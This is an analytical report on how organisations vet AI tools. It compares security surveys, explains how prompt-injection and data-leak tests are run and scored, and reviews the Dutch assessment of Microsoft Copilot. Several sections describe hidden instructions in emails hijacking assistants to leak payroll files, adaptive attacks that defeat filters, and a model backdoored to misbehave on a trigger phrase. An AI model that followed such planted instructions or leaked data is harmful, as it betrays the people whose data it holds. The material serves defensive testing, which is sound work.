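The difference by size is plausible, because a large company is more likely to have a security team that can run an assessment. But the World Economic Forum overstates its finding when it says that the other 69% of small organisations lack adequate safeguards for deploying AI securely, because it asked only whether they had a process for assessing tools. A 20-person firm that lets staff use one chatbot with no connection to its files may have no such process and still run less risk than a bank whose thoroughly assessed assistant reads every mailbox.

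The gap is wider when organisations are grouped by resilience. In the World Economic Forum's 2026 edition, 71% of highly resilient organisations reviewed AI tools periodically, compared with 20% of those with insufficient resilience. The two groups had roughly 150 and 140 respondents, so the 51-point difference has a margin of error of about ten points. Among the less resilient organisations, 55% had no process for assessing the tools, compared with 10% of the highly resilient ones.

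The Forum lists assessing AI tools among the hallmarks of a resilient organisation, but the survey can't show that assessments make organisations more resilient. Respondents rated their own organisations, and a CISO who has just set up a review process has one more reason to give a high rating. Money and staff could also explain both the reviews and the resilience. In the same edition, 78% of the highly resilient organisations said that they had the skills to meet their security objectives, compared with 15% of the others. A company with enough skilled people can both recover quickly from an attack and assess new AI tools, even if the assessments don't help it recover.

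The Forum's data cover opinions about resilience at one point in time and include no count of incidents. Better evidence would come from following similar organisations over several years and comparing incidents at those that introduced reviews with incidents at those that didn't.

The less resilient group also seems to find AI harder to assess than ordinary suppliers. Among these organisations, 48% assessed their suppliers' security maturity, but only 39% assessed AI tools. In the highly resilient group, 74% assessed suppliers and 83% assessed AI tools. The comparison is loose because the supplier question asked people to tick items from a list, and people often leave boxes unticked. Still, a plausible reason for the pattern is that an organisation with few specialists can easily miss AI features that arrive in software updates.

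### A random sample of British businesses

The UK's Cyber Security Breaches Survey is a better guide to ordinary companies. Ipsos surveyed 2,112 randomly selected businesses for DSIT, mostly by telephone, between August and December 2025. It weighted the answers to match the UK's mix of business sizes, sectors and regions. The survey excludes sole traders and businesses with no IT or online presence. Its fieldwork overlapped with the Forum's.

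DSIT asked about AI for the first time in this edition. 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it, a total of 31%. Of these businesses, 24% had cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks of AI, another 38% planned to introduce some within 12 months, and 31% had no such plans. Charities gave similar answers, and 27% of those using or considering AI had such practices in place.

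The 24% equals about 7% of all businesses. The lower figure is unhelpful on its own because 45% of businesses said AI was not relevant to them, so they had little reason to prepare for it.

Part of the gap between 24% and 64% comes from including businesses that were only considering AI, which might sensibly wait until they have chosen a tool. But even if every business with practices had already adopted AI, the rate among adopters would be 7.4 out of 21, or about 35%, so the true figure for adopters can't be much higher than that.

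Business size matters much more. DSIT weights its results to a population in which most firms have fewer than ten employees, so its totals stay close to the figures for those firms. Its report breaks down AI adoption by size (39% of medium businesses and 45% of large ones have adopted some tools), but it does not break down the 24% figure. Answers to three related questions show that security practices are much more common in larger businesses.

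| Security practice in the UK survey | All businesses | Large businesses (250 or more employees) |
|---|---|---|
| Formally reviewed the risks from immediate suppliers | 15% | 48% |
| Carried out a cyber security risk assessment | 30% | 72% |
| Considered security to a large extent when buying software | 22% | 69% |

These figures allow a rough estimate for AI. The odds that a large business reviews its suppliers are 48 to 52, about five times the odds for all businesses, which are 15 to 85. If the same ratio held for AI practices, the 24% would become 62% among large businesses. The same calculation for the other two rows gives 65% and 71%. On this estimate, size alone could account for most or all of the gap with the Forum's 64%. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because small firms that adopt AI are likely to be better organised than small firms in general, so size would make less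 difference among adopters. The survey also included only 155 large businesses, so each of their percentages has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

The two surveys also define "large" and "small" differently. The Forum's 2025 edition appears to group organisations by annual revenue, with "small" meaning less than $250 million and "large" more than $5.5 billion. Its 2026 edition goes by number of employees and counts organisations with up to 1,000 as small. A manufacturer with 600 staff is therefore large by DSIT's definition but small by the Forum's, and the Forum's 31% for small organisations covers many companies that would be unusually large in the British sample.

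The difference in wording could raise or lower DSIT's figure relative to the Forum's. DSIT asked about practices or processes for managing AI's risks, which could include a rule against pasting customer data into chatbots as well as a check before deployment, so it should be easier to say yes. But DSIT also describes the question as being about specific practices for AI, so a firm that puts AI tools through the same checks as any other software might say no to DSIT and yes to the Forum.

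The low British figure seems less specific to AI given that only 30% of businesses carried out any cyber security risk assessment. Many small firms don't assess security risks of any kind, including those from AI. If all of the 38% with plans followed through, the total would reach 62%. That seems unlikely, because security habits can weaken. The share of small businesses (10 to 49 employees) carrying out risk assessments fell from 48% to 41% in a year.

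### Checks on suppliers

Most companies buy their AI tools, so DSIT's survey data on supplier reviews are the closest British measure of vetting as the Forum describes it. DSIT found that the share of businesses formally reviewing their immediate suppliers rose with business size, from 12% of those with fewer than ten employees to 22% of small, 30% of medium and 48% of large businesses.

Far fewer British businesses looked beyond their immediate suppliers. Only 6% of all businesses and 24% of large ones formally reviewed the risks from their wider supply chain. This matters for AI because the company that runs the model is often the supplier's own supplier. Some businesses that don't review that company may still cover it in the contract.

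Many firms seem to rely on the supplier's reputation instead. When asked about buying software, 38% of businesses said security was not a major concern because they bought from established companies, which was the most common answer. This is reasonable for a shop with four employees, since it could learn little from a security questionnaire and a well-known supplier probably protects data better than the shop does. It works less well for AI assistants, because a company can't learn from a supplier's reputation which of its own folders are open to everyone.

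The share of large companies requiring suppliers to hold some security standard or accreditation rose from 21% to 41% in a year. One large property company told DSIT's interviewers that it now insists on Cyber Essentials Plus, a British certificate, because it involves an outside technical test and suppliers can't just assess themselves. The certificate covers basic controls such as firewalls and software updates, so it provides little evidence of whether a hidden instruction in an email could take over an AI assistant.

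### What a "yes" can hide

Neither survey covered what the checks consist of. Security specialists Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu came closer in their AI Security Decisions Report, which asked over 300 security professionals how their organisations protect AI. Zeltser and Yu promote their own framework for organising AI defences, and their respondents were volunteers, probably including many people who already follow their work. If anything, these respondents' organisations should be ahead of the average company in protecting AI.

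Even so, Zeltser (2026) reports in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* that respondents most often protected AI with the general-purpose security tools and processes they already had. Features built in by AI and cloud providers came second, followed by controls that organisations built themselves, and products made specifically for AI came last. Many of the Forum's "yes" answers may therefore refer to existing software checks applied to AI tools. Such checks can catch familiar faults but may not test how a tool responds to instructions in a stranger's email.

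Zeltser names three parts that turn a chatbot into an agent: the software that connects the model to tools and data, the text that flows through the agent as it works, and the credentials it uses to act. These parts were the least likely to have their own controls, although respondents most often named the text and the credentials as their greatest worry. Existing controls may still protect them, but the finding suggests that organisations are approving agents before deciding how to secure the parts that worry them most.

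Responsibility for AI security decisions was also often unclear. The CISO or central security leadership had primary responsibility at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said that several leaders shared responsibility with no primary owner, and another one in eight said that their organisation hadn't yet decided who was responsible. Respondents in the undecided group were about twice as likely as those whose CISO was in charge to report having no dedicated AI control, though this ratio is imprecise because the group probably contained only about 40 people.

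*Assessing AI deployment risks and security challenges* (Milburn, 2026) reports a survey of 3,700 business and IT decision-makers by TrendAI, a security supplier. It found that 67% had felt pressure to approve AI projects despite security concerns. One in seven described the concerns as "extreme" but went ahead anyway. This second finding is more serious because those people reported what they did, not only the pressure they felt. TrendAI gains if companies think their defences lag behind their AI projects.

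A firm can truthfully tell the Forum that it assesses AI tools before deploying them even if nobody there can enforce the findings. A manager at a medium-sized British wholesaler or retailer told DSIT's interviewers about a new customer database that didn't support multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The manager raised the fault at the start, but the company adopted the product anyway. The database wasn't an AI tool, but a firm could treat an AI assistant the same way.

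In ISACA's 2026 AI Pulse Poll, only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. 56% didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system during a security incident. ISACA's article on the poll gives no sample size, and ISACA sells training and certificates in this field. Some respondents may also have been auditors who didn't know the answer but had colleagues in operations who did. Even so, many organisations that assess a tool before launch have probably never practised switching it off.

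Small changes in wording produce very different totals in these surveys. ISACA found that 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, and TrendAI found that about the same share had a comprehensive one, while nearly all the companies in BlackFog's survey had some policy on AI use. The surveys covered different companies, but the word "comprehensive" probably explains much of the gap. The Forum asked only whether organisations had "a process", and its 64% might have been far lower had it asked about a formal and comprehensive one.

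ISACA's figure for policies had risen ten points from 28% a year earlier, much less than the Forum's 27-point increase. This is a further reason to doubt that organisations' control over AI improved as fast as the Forum's headline implies. Decision-makers also seem unconvinced by their arrangements. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a November survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half of whom said their AI could act on its own. The 87% is less informative than it looks, since few people in any field would say that their controls need no improvement.

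### Which figure fits which companies

The 64% figure comes from people who answered the Forum's questionnaire in autumn 2025, a group with unusually close links to the security profession, so it does not show that two-thirds of companies assess their AI tools. The defensible figure for British businesses that use or are considering AI is 24%, which covers any AI security practice, not just assessment before deployment.

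None of the surveys here directly measures how many firms of 5,000 people assess AI tools before deploying them. Estimates from DSIT's data suggest 60% or a little more among large British businesses, while the 48% that formally review their suppliers suggests a lower figure. The evidence supports only a rough range of half to two-thirds. A company of this size with no process is therefore in a large minority, and it can't easily justify this by pointing to its competitors.

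None of these percentages shows how many of an organisation's tools are assessed. Suppose a company uses 20 AI tools. Its security team examined five, ten arrived through software updates, and staff adopted the other five without asking. The company can truthfully say it has an assessment process, but three-quarters of its tools went into use unexamined. That may be a sensible use of the team's time if the five it examined include the assistant that reads everyone's mail, but not if they are just the ones somebody remembered to register.

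It is equally uncertain how thorough these assessments are. One company may only read and file a supplier's certificate, while another plants a fake payroll document and tries to make the assistant reveal it, yet both would tell a survey that they assess AI tools. A more useful survey would ask how many AI tools an organisation had refused in the past year, or approved only after changes. A low number could mean that staff propose only safe tools, but a company that has assessed 50 tools without refusing or changing any has reason to review its process.

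## What security tests of AI systems can and cannot measure

A company can run a small security test by planting a fake payroll document and trying to make its AI assistant reveal it. Larger tests follow the same pattern. The testers give the assistant an ordinary job in a simulated office, such as summarising the morning's mail, and hide an attack in something it will read. They write down beforehand what counts as a successful attack, for example the assistant sending any part of the payroll file to an outside address. They then run the job many times and divide the number of successful attacks by the number of attempts to get the attack success rate.

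The definition of a successful attack can change the result as much as the choice of assistant. If, in 100 attempts, the assistant opens the payroll file 12 times, puts salaries into a draft 5 times and sends the draft twice, the attack success rate is 12%, 5% or 2%, depending on which of these steps counts as success. Testers also have to check the outgoing mail, because a hijacked assistant may not mention what it sent.

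An assistant that ignored every email would resist all these attacks but be useless. AgentDojo, a free test kit from researchers at ETH Zurich, therefore measures both how often attacks succeed and how well an assistant completes its legitimate tasks. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* gives instructions for running the kit. A buyer should ask a supplier for both numbers, because the supplier can lower the attack success rate by making the assistant refuse more requests.

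### Testing a model and testing a whole tool

Suppliers often test the model alone, without the filters, permissions and connected data of the finished tool. Such a test measures how readily the model follows a hidden instruction, but the customer also needs to know what damage this could cause in the finished tool.

Safeguards added around a model can greatly change its test results. In July 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a document describing a model's safety tests, for Claude Opus 5. It includes attacks on several Claude models working in a web browser. Without added safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 3.7% against Opus 5. None succeeded against either model once Anthropic switched on "auto mode", which scans incoming text for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder points out that the zero result applies only to products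 with auto mode turned on.

A company that builds its own assistant on another company's model may not get these protections. VentureBeat warned buyers in June 2026 that Anthropic's browser figures with safeguards on did not apply to models reached through its API, the connection that programmers use. It advised buyers to get written confirmation of which figure applies to their set-up.

Testing a model on its own can also make a tool look more dangerous than it is. If the example firm blocks its assistant from sending mail outside the company, a hidden instruction to email the payroll file to an outside address will fail even if the model attempts to follow it. But such a test can also miss risks in the rest of the tool. A supplier's outdated search index can show a file to someone who has lost access to it, however well the model resists attack, and only a test with the firm's own accounts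 and folders would reveal that.

### Leak tests with dummy files

The simplest leak test uses ordinary questions rather than hidden instructions. To avoid putting anyone's real data at risk, an administrator creates a payroll file for an invented employee, Marion Tressider, with a salary of £83,417, and saves it in a folder that only HR can open. A tester with an ordinary account then asks the assistant who Marion Tressider is, what people in her department earn and which files mention her. If the invented name or salary appears in an answer, the assistant has leaked the file.

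Distinctive details in the file make a leak easy to recognise, because a common detail such as a £40,000 salary could have come from another source. A search for one secret code word would miss an answer that paraphrased the rest of the file. The tester should also count partial leaks, such as a revealing file name or a rough summary.

If nothing leaks, the permissions may be working, or the assistant may not have indexed the folder yet. To find out which, the tester can ask the same questions from an HR account, which should get the answers if the folder has been indexed. The administrator then removes that account's access, and the tester asks again after an hour and after a day. This measures how long the assistant keeps answering from a copy with old permissions.

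An AI assistant that can take actions may also leak data through its own mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but left a safe way to complete every task. The rate of data exfiltration, or sending data where it should not go, was 14.1% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.3% for Astra.

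OpenAI then gave the models its customers' default policy on when to ask the user for approval. Sol's rate fell to 8.8%, but Astra's stayed about the same, at 4.5%. Perhaps Astra didn't classify the remaining disclosures as actions that needed approval. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary office tasks end in a leak. But they suggest that a firm shouldn't rely on approval prompts alone to stop leaks.

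### What 300 failed attacks can show

If the example firm tries 300 attacks on its assistant and all of them fail, the measured attack success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. Call the true rate p and assume that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that all 300 fail is then (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

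(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

The firm can therefore be reasonably confident that attacks of this kind succeed no more than about 1% of the time. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of failed attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

Whether a 1% attack success rate is low enough depends on how often attackers try. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

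| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | More than 99.9% |

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who emails 100 employees has a 63% chance of at least one success. A test in which all 300 attempts fail can't rule out a 1% success rate. When Anthropic launched an earlier version of its browser extension, it wrote that a 1% attack success rate still represented meaningful risk.

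Small tests also often cannot distinguish between products with similar security. If 3 of 300 attacks succeed against one assistant and 9 of 300 against another, the success rate is three times as high for the second, but two equally secure assistants would show a gap at least that large, in either direction, by chance nearly one time in ten.

### When attempts are not independent

A tester might make 300 attempts by sending 30 different emails ten times each. If the assistant reacts to a given email in much the same way every time, the 300 attempts provide little more information than 30 would, and the upper limit is closer to 10% than to 1%.

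Anthropic's tests show that successful attacks can cluster in a single scenario. When Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, about 15 of 2,800 attack attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All of them occurred in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%. The average therefore greatly understates the risk in that scenario, while repeated attacks in any of the other 13 might all fail.

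A formula that treats repeated attacks as independent can overstate how much persistence helps when it uses one average success rate for both easy and hard targets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in 38% of cases after ten attempts and in 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

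An attacker who learns from failure has the opposite effect. They can drop the messages the assistant ignored and improve the rest, so the chance of success rises with each attempt. Suppose it is 1% for the first 50 attempts and 5% for the next 50. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 95%, compared with 63% if it had stayed at 1% throughout. A test that sends the same prepared attacks to every product can't measure this improvement.

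### Old attacks and new ones

The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured the effect of new attacks in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the experiment, which used AgentDojo to test an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models at resisting hijacking.

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task from the user and encounters planted text containing instructions for a harmful one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task.

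The strongest attack already in the kit succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then devised new attacks specifically for this model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on others, so the result didn't depend on tailoring an attack to one task. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the team had not designed them for.

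A buyer who saw only the 11% figure would have thought the agent was fairly resistant. More attempts with the old attack would have made that figure more precise without bringing it closer to 81%. The margin of error in a security test covers chance variation among the attacks the testers used, but not the attacks they didn't think of.

CAISI also repeated its attacks on five harmful tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% when counting at least one success in 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one in 25 would almost certainly have worked, so some tasks must have been much harder than others.

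The average also mixed harms of very different severity. One task was to send a harmless email to an untrusted recipient, and another was to steal and delete the user's largest files and demand a ransom. The file theft had a low success rate, but CAISI argues that a rare success could matter more than many harmless emails. The example firm should therefore set one pass mark for sending payroll data outside the company and another for minor actions such as adding a meeting to someone's calendar.

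### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

A few government testers can try only a limited number of attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on a public competition that drew almost 2,000 people between 8 March and 6 April 2025. Gray Swan ran the competition and offered $171,800 in prizes, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. Contestants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, trying to make them leak confidential data, take forbidden actions, produce prohibited content or pursue goals that conflicted with their rules.

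*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in which participants made about 1.8 million attack attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about 3.4% of the time. The study gives the overall attack success rate as 12.7%, probably because it divides successes by user sessions, and a session can include several attempts. Since both percentages describe the same competition, a buyer comparing two products needs to check that their suppliers counted in the same way.

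The contestants broke every model on every type of behaviour they targeted. Attacks made directly in conversation with the agent succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for attacks placed in outside material that the agent read. For breaches of confidentiality alone, the rates were 7.8% and 29.8%. The higher figures are more relevant to the example firm, since a stranger can't chat with its assistant but can email its staff.

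Automated judges decided most cases, and experts from the British and American institutes reviewed appeals. Contestants had reason to appeal rejected attacks but little reason to report attacks that were wrongly accepted, so the published attack success rates may be somewhat high. The researchers later used a stricter automated judge to select 4,700 successful attacks for a reusable test, the Agent Red Teaming benchmark.

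With one attack from that set, the 19 models tested broke the rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. After ten attacks, most models were close to 100%. These rates are much higher than the competition's 12.7% because the benchmark measures resistance to proven attacks. The researchers kept only attacks that had already worked against some model, while the competition's rate counts every attack the contestants tried.

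More capable models were not reliably more secure. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, but it wasn't correspondingly harder to attack. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others from the same developer. A company therefore can't assume that a supplier's larger model is more secure, or that an attack that works on one assistant will fail on another built on a related model.

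### Results in late 2026

The best models have improved a lot since those tests. Anthropic stopped reporting the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its recent models had reached or nearly reached the maximum score. Its July 2026 card instead reports several harder tests. The table below shows some of the results with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched on. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

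| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no added safeguards | Opus 5, no added safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

Opus 4.8 came out in May 2026, so the rates for the model without safeguards fell by roughly 90% in two months. Attackers allowed 200 attempts still succeeded in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios, and the safeguards reduced that number to four.

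The browser result is the most impressive. All 1,290 attempts failed, which puts the upper limit on the attacker's success rate at about 0.2% (3 divided by the number of attempts). That estimate assumes the attempts are independent, but attempts in the same scenario resemble one another. If the 129 scenarios are the independent units, the attacker could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios when given ten attempts at each. These limits apply only to attackers of the same skill.

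Anthropic says these tests favour the attacker in two ways, because real criminals don't usually know the exact set-up and risk detection if they try repeatedly. But the coding test may also favour the model, because its automated attacker, made by Gray Swan, was trained on earlier models and not retrained for Opus 5. By contrast, CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% came from people designing attacks for the specific model they were testing. When Anthropic published the card, it was still setting up a programme to pay outsiders for successful attacks on Opus 5.

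OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra shows how much test results depend on who supplies the attacks. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also used to train Astra, so a high score partly shows that the training worked. In Gray Swan's test, an attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

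Anthropic's card gives Sol a rate of 20.0% on a Gray Swan test, compared with 27.0% on OpenAI's version, which allowed the same number of attempts. The two versions used different attacks. Anthropic's had 1,130 from early 2026, while OpenAI's had 1,810, including some from April. Astra's 8.5% on OpenAI's version therefore should not be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0% on Anthropic's. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's on the same version, and Opus 5's was a tenth. This suggests that Opus 5 was more resistant than Astra, especially as OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards and Anthropic tested Opus 5 without them, but only a test of both models on the same attacks could confirm it.

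The gap between direct and hidden attacks has also persisted. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that the GPT-5.6 models rarely failed when attackers addressed them directly, but failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. OpenAI reports 99.99% resistance to direct attempts to override Astra's instructions. Buyers should check whether a supplier's headline figure covers only direct attacks.

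The July figures no longer cover Anthropic's newest models, because the company announced two more on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Whether a good result should reassure a buyer

VentureBeat doubts that buyers can learn much from suppliers' tests. In June it compared four suppliers and found that no two had measured the same thing. Anthropic reported a 31.5% attack success rate for Opus 4.8 in a browser without safeguards. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on its connectors, the links between the model and other services. Google gave no figure for Gemini 3, and Meta had tested its protective software rather than a model.

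OpenAI tested its model with attacks it already knew, while Anthropic's attackers adapted to the model's responses. Anthropic's test was harder and produced the worst-looking number. A hurried buyer would conclude that OpenAI's model was far safer, since 0.963 seems to mean that fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded. If buyers penalise suppliers for such results, suppliers will have a reason to choose easier tests.

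Defences that pass tests using a fixed set of known attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt, and Anthropic warns that such tests can create a false sense of security. A low attack success rate can do harm if a firm relies on it to give an assistant permissions it would otherwise have withheld. The supplier may have tested a model that could only read a web page, while the firm's assistant can also search payroll and send mail.

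CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that differences in how models perform in security tests can inform customers about the risks of the models they are considering. It discusses the contest that Dziemian and colleagues described, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to break AI models and succeeded far more often against some models than others.

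This argument works only if a model that does better against one set of attacks also tends to do better against others. Some evidence from the same contest suggests that it does. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but attacks that worked on weaker models were less likely to work on the most resistant ones. If resistance were specific to each attack, attacks should have transferred about equally well in both directions.

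Anthropic's results show that such rankings can change from one test to another. On Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. In the browser test without safeguards, Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rate at 0.93%, followed by Opus 5 at 3.7% and Mythos 5 at 29.7%. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attacks on the older Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen.

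A buyer can therefore give weight to a large difference between products if the same attackers tested both on the kind of work the buyer has in mind. A tenfold gap on Gray Swan's benchmark is a good reason to prefer one model over otherwise similar alternatives, but a gap between 2.0% and 2.6%, or between scores from different tests, is not.

Tests are also good at finding gross faults in few attempts. If hidden instructions work 30% of the time, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of exposing the problem. One successful theft of the dummy payroll file proves that the assistant can leak it, but the assistant may still be able to leak the file even after a hundred failed attempts. The firm should treat a serious fault as a reason to stop the launch. If the assistant passes, the firm can begin a limited trial with the same restrictions still in place.

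Schneier on Security takes a similar middle position, arguing that prevention is impossible in general but that defenders are getting much better at blocking specific cases. An office assistant with narrow permissions is one such case, so the firm can benefit from that progress without assuming that the next attacker will use a method it has already tested.

### What a customer can test from outside

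The example firm can control what the assistant reads and observe what it does, even though it can't inspect the rented model's internal calculations or training data. The firm can set up test accounts with invented mail, connect them to the assistant in the configuration the firm plans to use, and compare the results with its rules for success. These accounts should hold no real customer data, and their outgoing mail should go only to addresses the firm controls. The firm should get the supplier's permission, since the contract may forbid security testing.

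A firm with programmers can run AgentDojo on a model through the supplier's API to get scores and logs, and could compare two candidate models under the same conditions. But this tests the model in AgentDojo's simulated office, without the firm's permissions or the finished product's filters. Because the kit is public, developers may also have prepared their models for its attacks. A small test of the actual assistant the firm plans to launch would be more informative.

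VentureBeat advises customers to ask suppliers for test results on the relevant type of work, with and without safeguards, and for proof that outsiders tried to break the product with attacks adapted to it. A firm without specialists could pay outside testers for a few days. The testers should know the assistant's permissions and be free to revise their attacks, because using only a standard list of attacks has the same weakness as fixed tests.

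An assistant may pass a security test because its model resists attacks or because a filter blocks them, and the test result may be the same in both cases. To tell which, the firm can switch off one safeguard at a time, where the supplier allows it, and repeat the test. If no attacks succeed with the filter on but a fifth succeed with it off, the firm knows that it relies heavily on the filter and can require the supplier to give notice before changing it.

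Outside tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. If someone had tampered with a model's training so that it misbehaved only on reading a certain phrase, 300 ordinary attempts would almost certainly not include the phrase. The tests also show little of what happens on the supplier's own computers. The firm can delete a dummy file and confirm that the assistant no longer answers questions about it, but the supplier may still have a copy in its backups or logs. The firm also cannot tell from a few conversations whether the supplier is using its text for training, since a model can learn from a document without repeating it. For both, it has to rely on the contract and on auditors who can examine the supplier's systems.

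## Published reviews of AI tools and trials of outside testing

Most companies keep their assessments private, so outsiders rarely learn what vetting finds, though public bodies publish more. In the fullest published case, one country's government and universities questioned Microsoft about its Copilot assistant for 17 months and still had two unresolved concerns at the end.

### How the Dutch assessed Copilot

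SURF is the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research. SLM Rijk, an office in the Dutch justice ministry, deals with Microsoft, Google and Amazon for the central government. Both wanted to know whether their members could lawfully use the paid version of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a user's mail and shared files. Some members were already trying it. According to Cursor's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s Copilot*, Eindhoven University of Technology began a pilot with 50 employees in May 2024, alongside twenty other institutions.

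The consultancy Privacy Company carried out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) of Microsoft 365 Copilot, published in December 2024. It identified four high risks and six low ones, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Privacy risks to Microsoft Copilot mapped out* (2025). The assessment covered only privacy, not the exposure of business secrets. SURF advised its members not to use Copilot for the time being. SLM Rijk, the ministry's office, concluded in a memo to government departments, *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), that they could not yet use Copilot legally, although small, supervised pilots could continue.

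| High risk in December 2024 | Microsoft's response | Rating in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People could not get a complete, understandable copy of the data about their use of Copilot | Promised a reading guide and explained the gaps | Low |
| Copilot might give wrong or incomplete information about people | Promised changes to the interface | Medium |
| Microsoft did not document what personal data it collected about use | Promised more detailed categories, with purposes and retention times | Low |
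| Long retention might allow someone to re-identify people in pseudonymised data | Set a limit of 18 months | Medium |

The assessors could establish much of this by reading. Three of the four high risks arose because Microsoft had not fully explained its "Required Service Data", the records it says it needs to run the service. According to a summary for members by IBD (2025), the information security service for Dutch municipalities, Microsoft published no list of the exact kinds of personal data it collected. It could formally keep personal data for as long as someone remained a user, plus 180 days, which might exceed ten years for a long-serving employee.

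Other findings came from technical tests, in which the assessors ran Copilot on Windows, on Macs and in browsers, intercepted its network traffic and found 208 types of telemetry event, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*. Intercepting traffic can show what data leaves a computer, but not how long Microsoft keeps it or why.

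Requests for personal data had a similar limit. The GDPR gives people a right to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, but Microsoft's replies were incomplete and hard to understand, and some fields were empty. Nobody outside the company could tell whether Microsoft was withholding data or had none. Microsoft later said it collects no data for those fields.

The accuracy tests were simpler. In one, the assessors asked about international data transfers, and Copilot suggested five recent scientific papers. The papers had different titles, but Copilot cited the same source for all five, one of ten articles stored in SharePoint. Any firm could run a test like this in an afternoon, but it could not learn how often such errors occur. Microsoft said that answers were becoming more reliable but did not give customers the results of its own measurements.

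### What negotiation changed

Before publication, SLM Rijk had repeatedly contacted Microsoft and suggested specific fixes, but Microsoft had made no concrete commitments. Publication seems to have helped. Belghmidi's *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA* reproduces the letter that followed, in which Aleš Holeček, one of Microsoft's chief technology officers, set a deadline of 4 April 2025.

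Holeček's firmest promise was the 18-month limit on diagnostic data, with exceptions for security and legal needs. He offered to discuss an industry standard for accuracy and to investigate ways for customers to evaluate Copilot's output themselves. He also wrote that Microsoft understood that SLM Rijk would amend its assessment to reflect that the concerns had been addressed. A supplier has an interest in tying its fixes to a better assessment, and a buyer that wants the product may be tempted to agree.

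De Ranitz reported in *Microsoft Update* that Microsoft had met its commitments before the deadline. On accuracy, the update cited a new ISO 42001 certificate, which covers how a company manages AI and does not measure how often Copilot gets a person's details wrong.

The assessors accepted only part of this. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) found two medium risks and nine low ones. SURF no longer advised against Copilot entirely, but it told institutions to be cautious and to weigh each use separately. The low ratings hold only if an institution takes the recommended measures, such as writing a policy on generative AI, blocking Copilot's access to the Bing search engine and monitoring the quality of the work produced with it.

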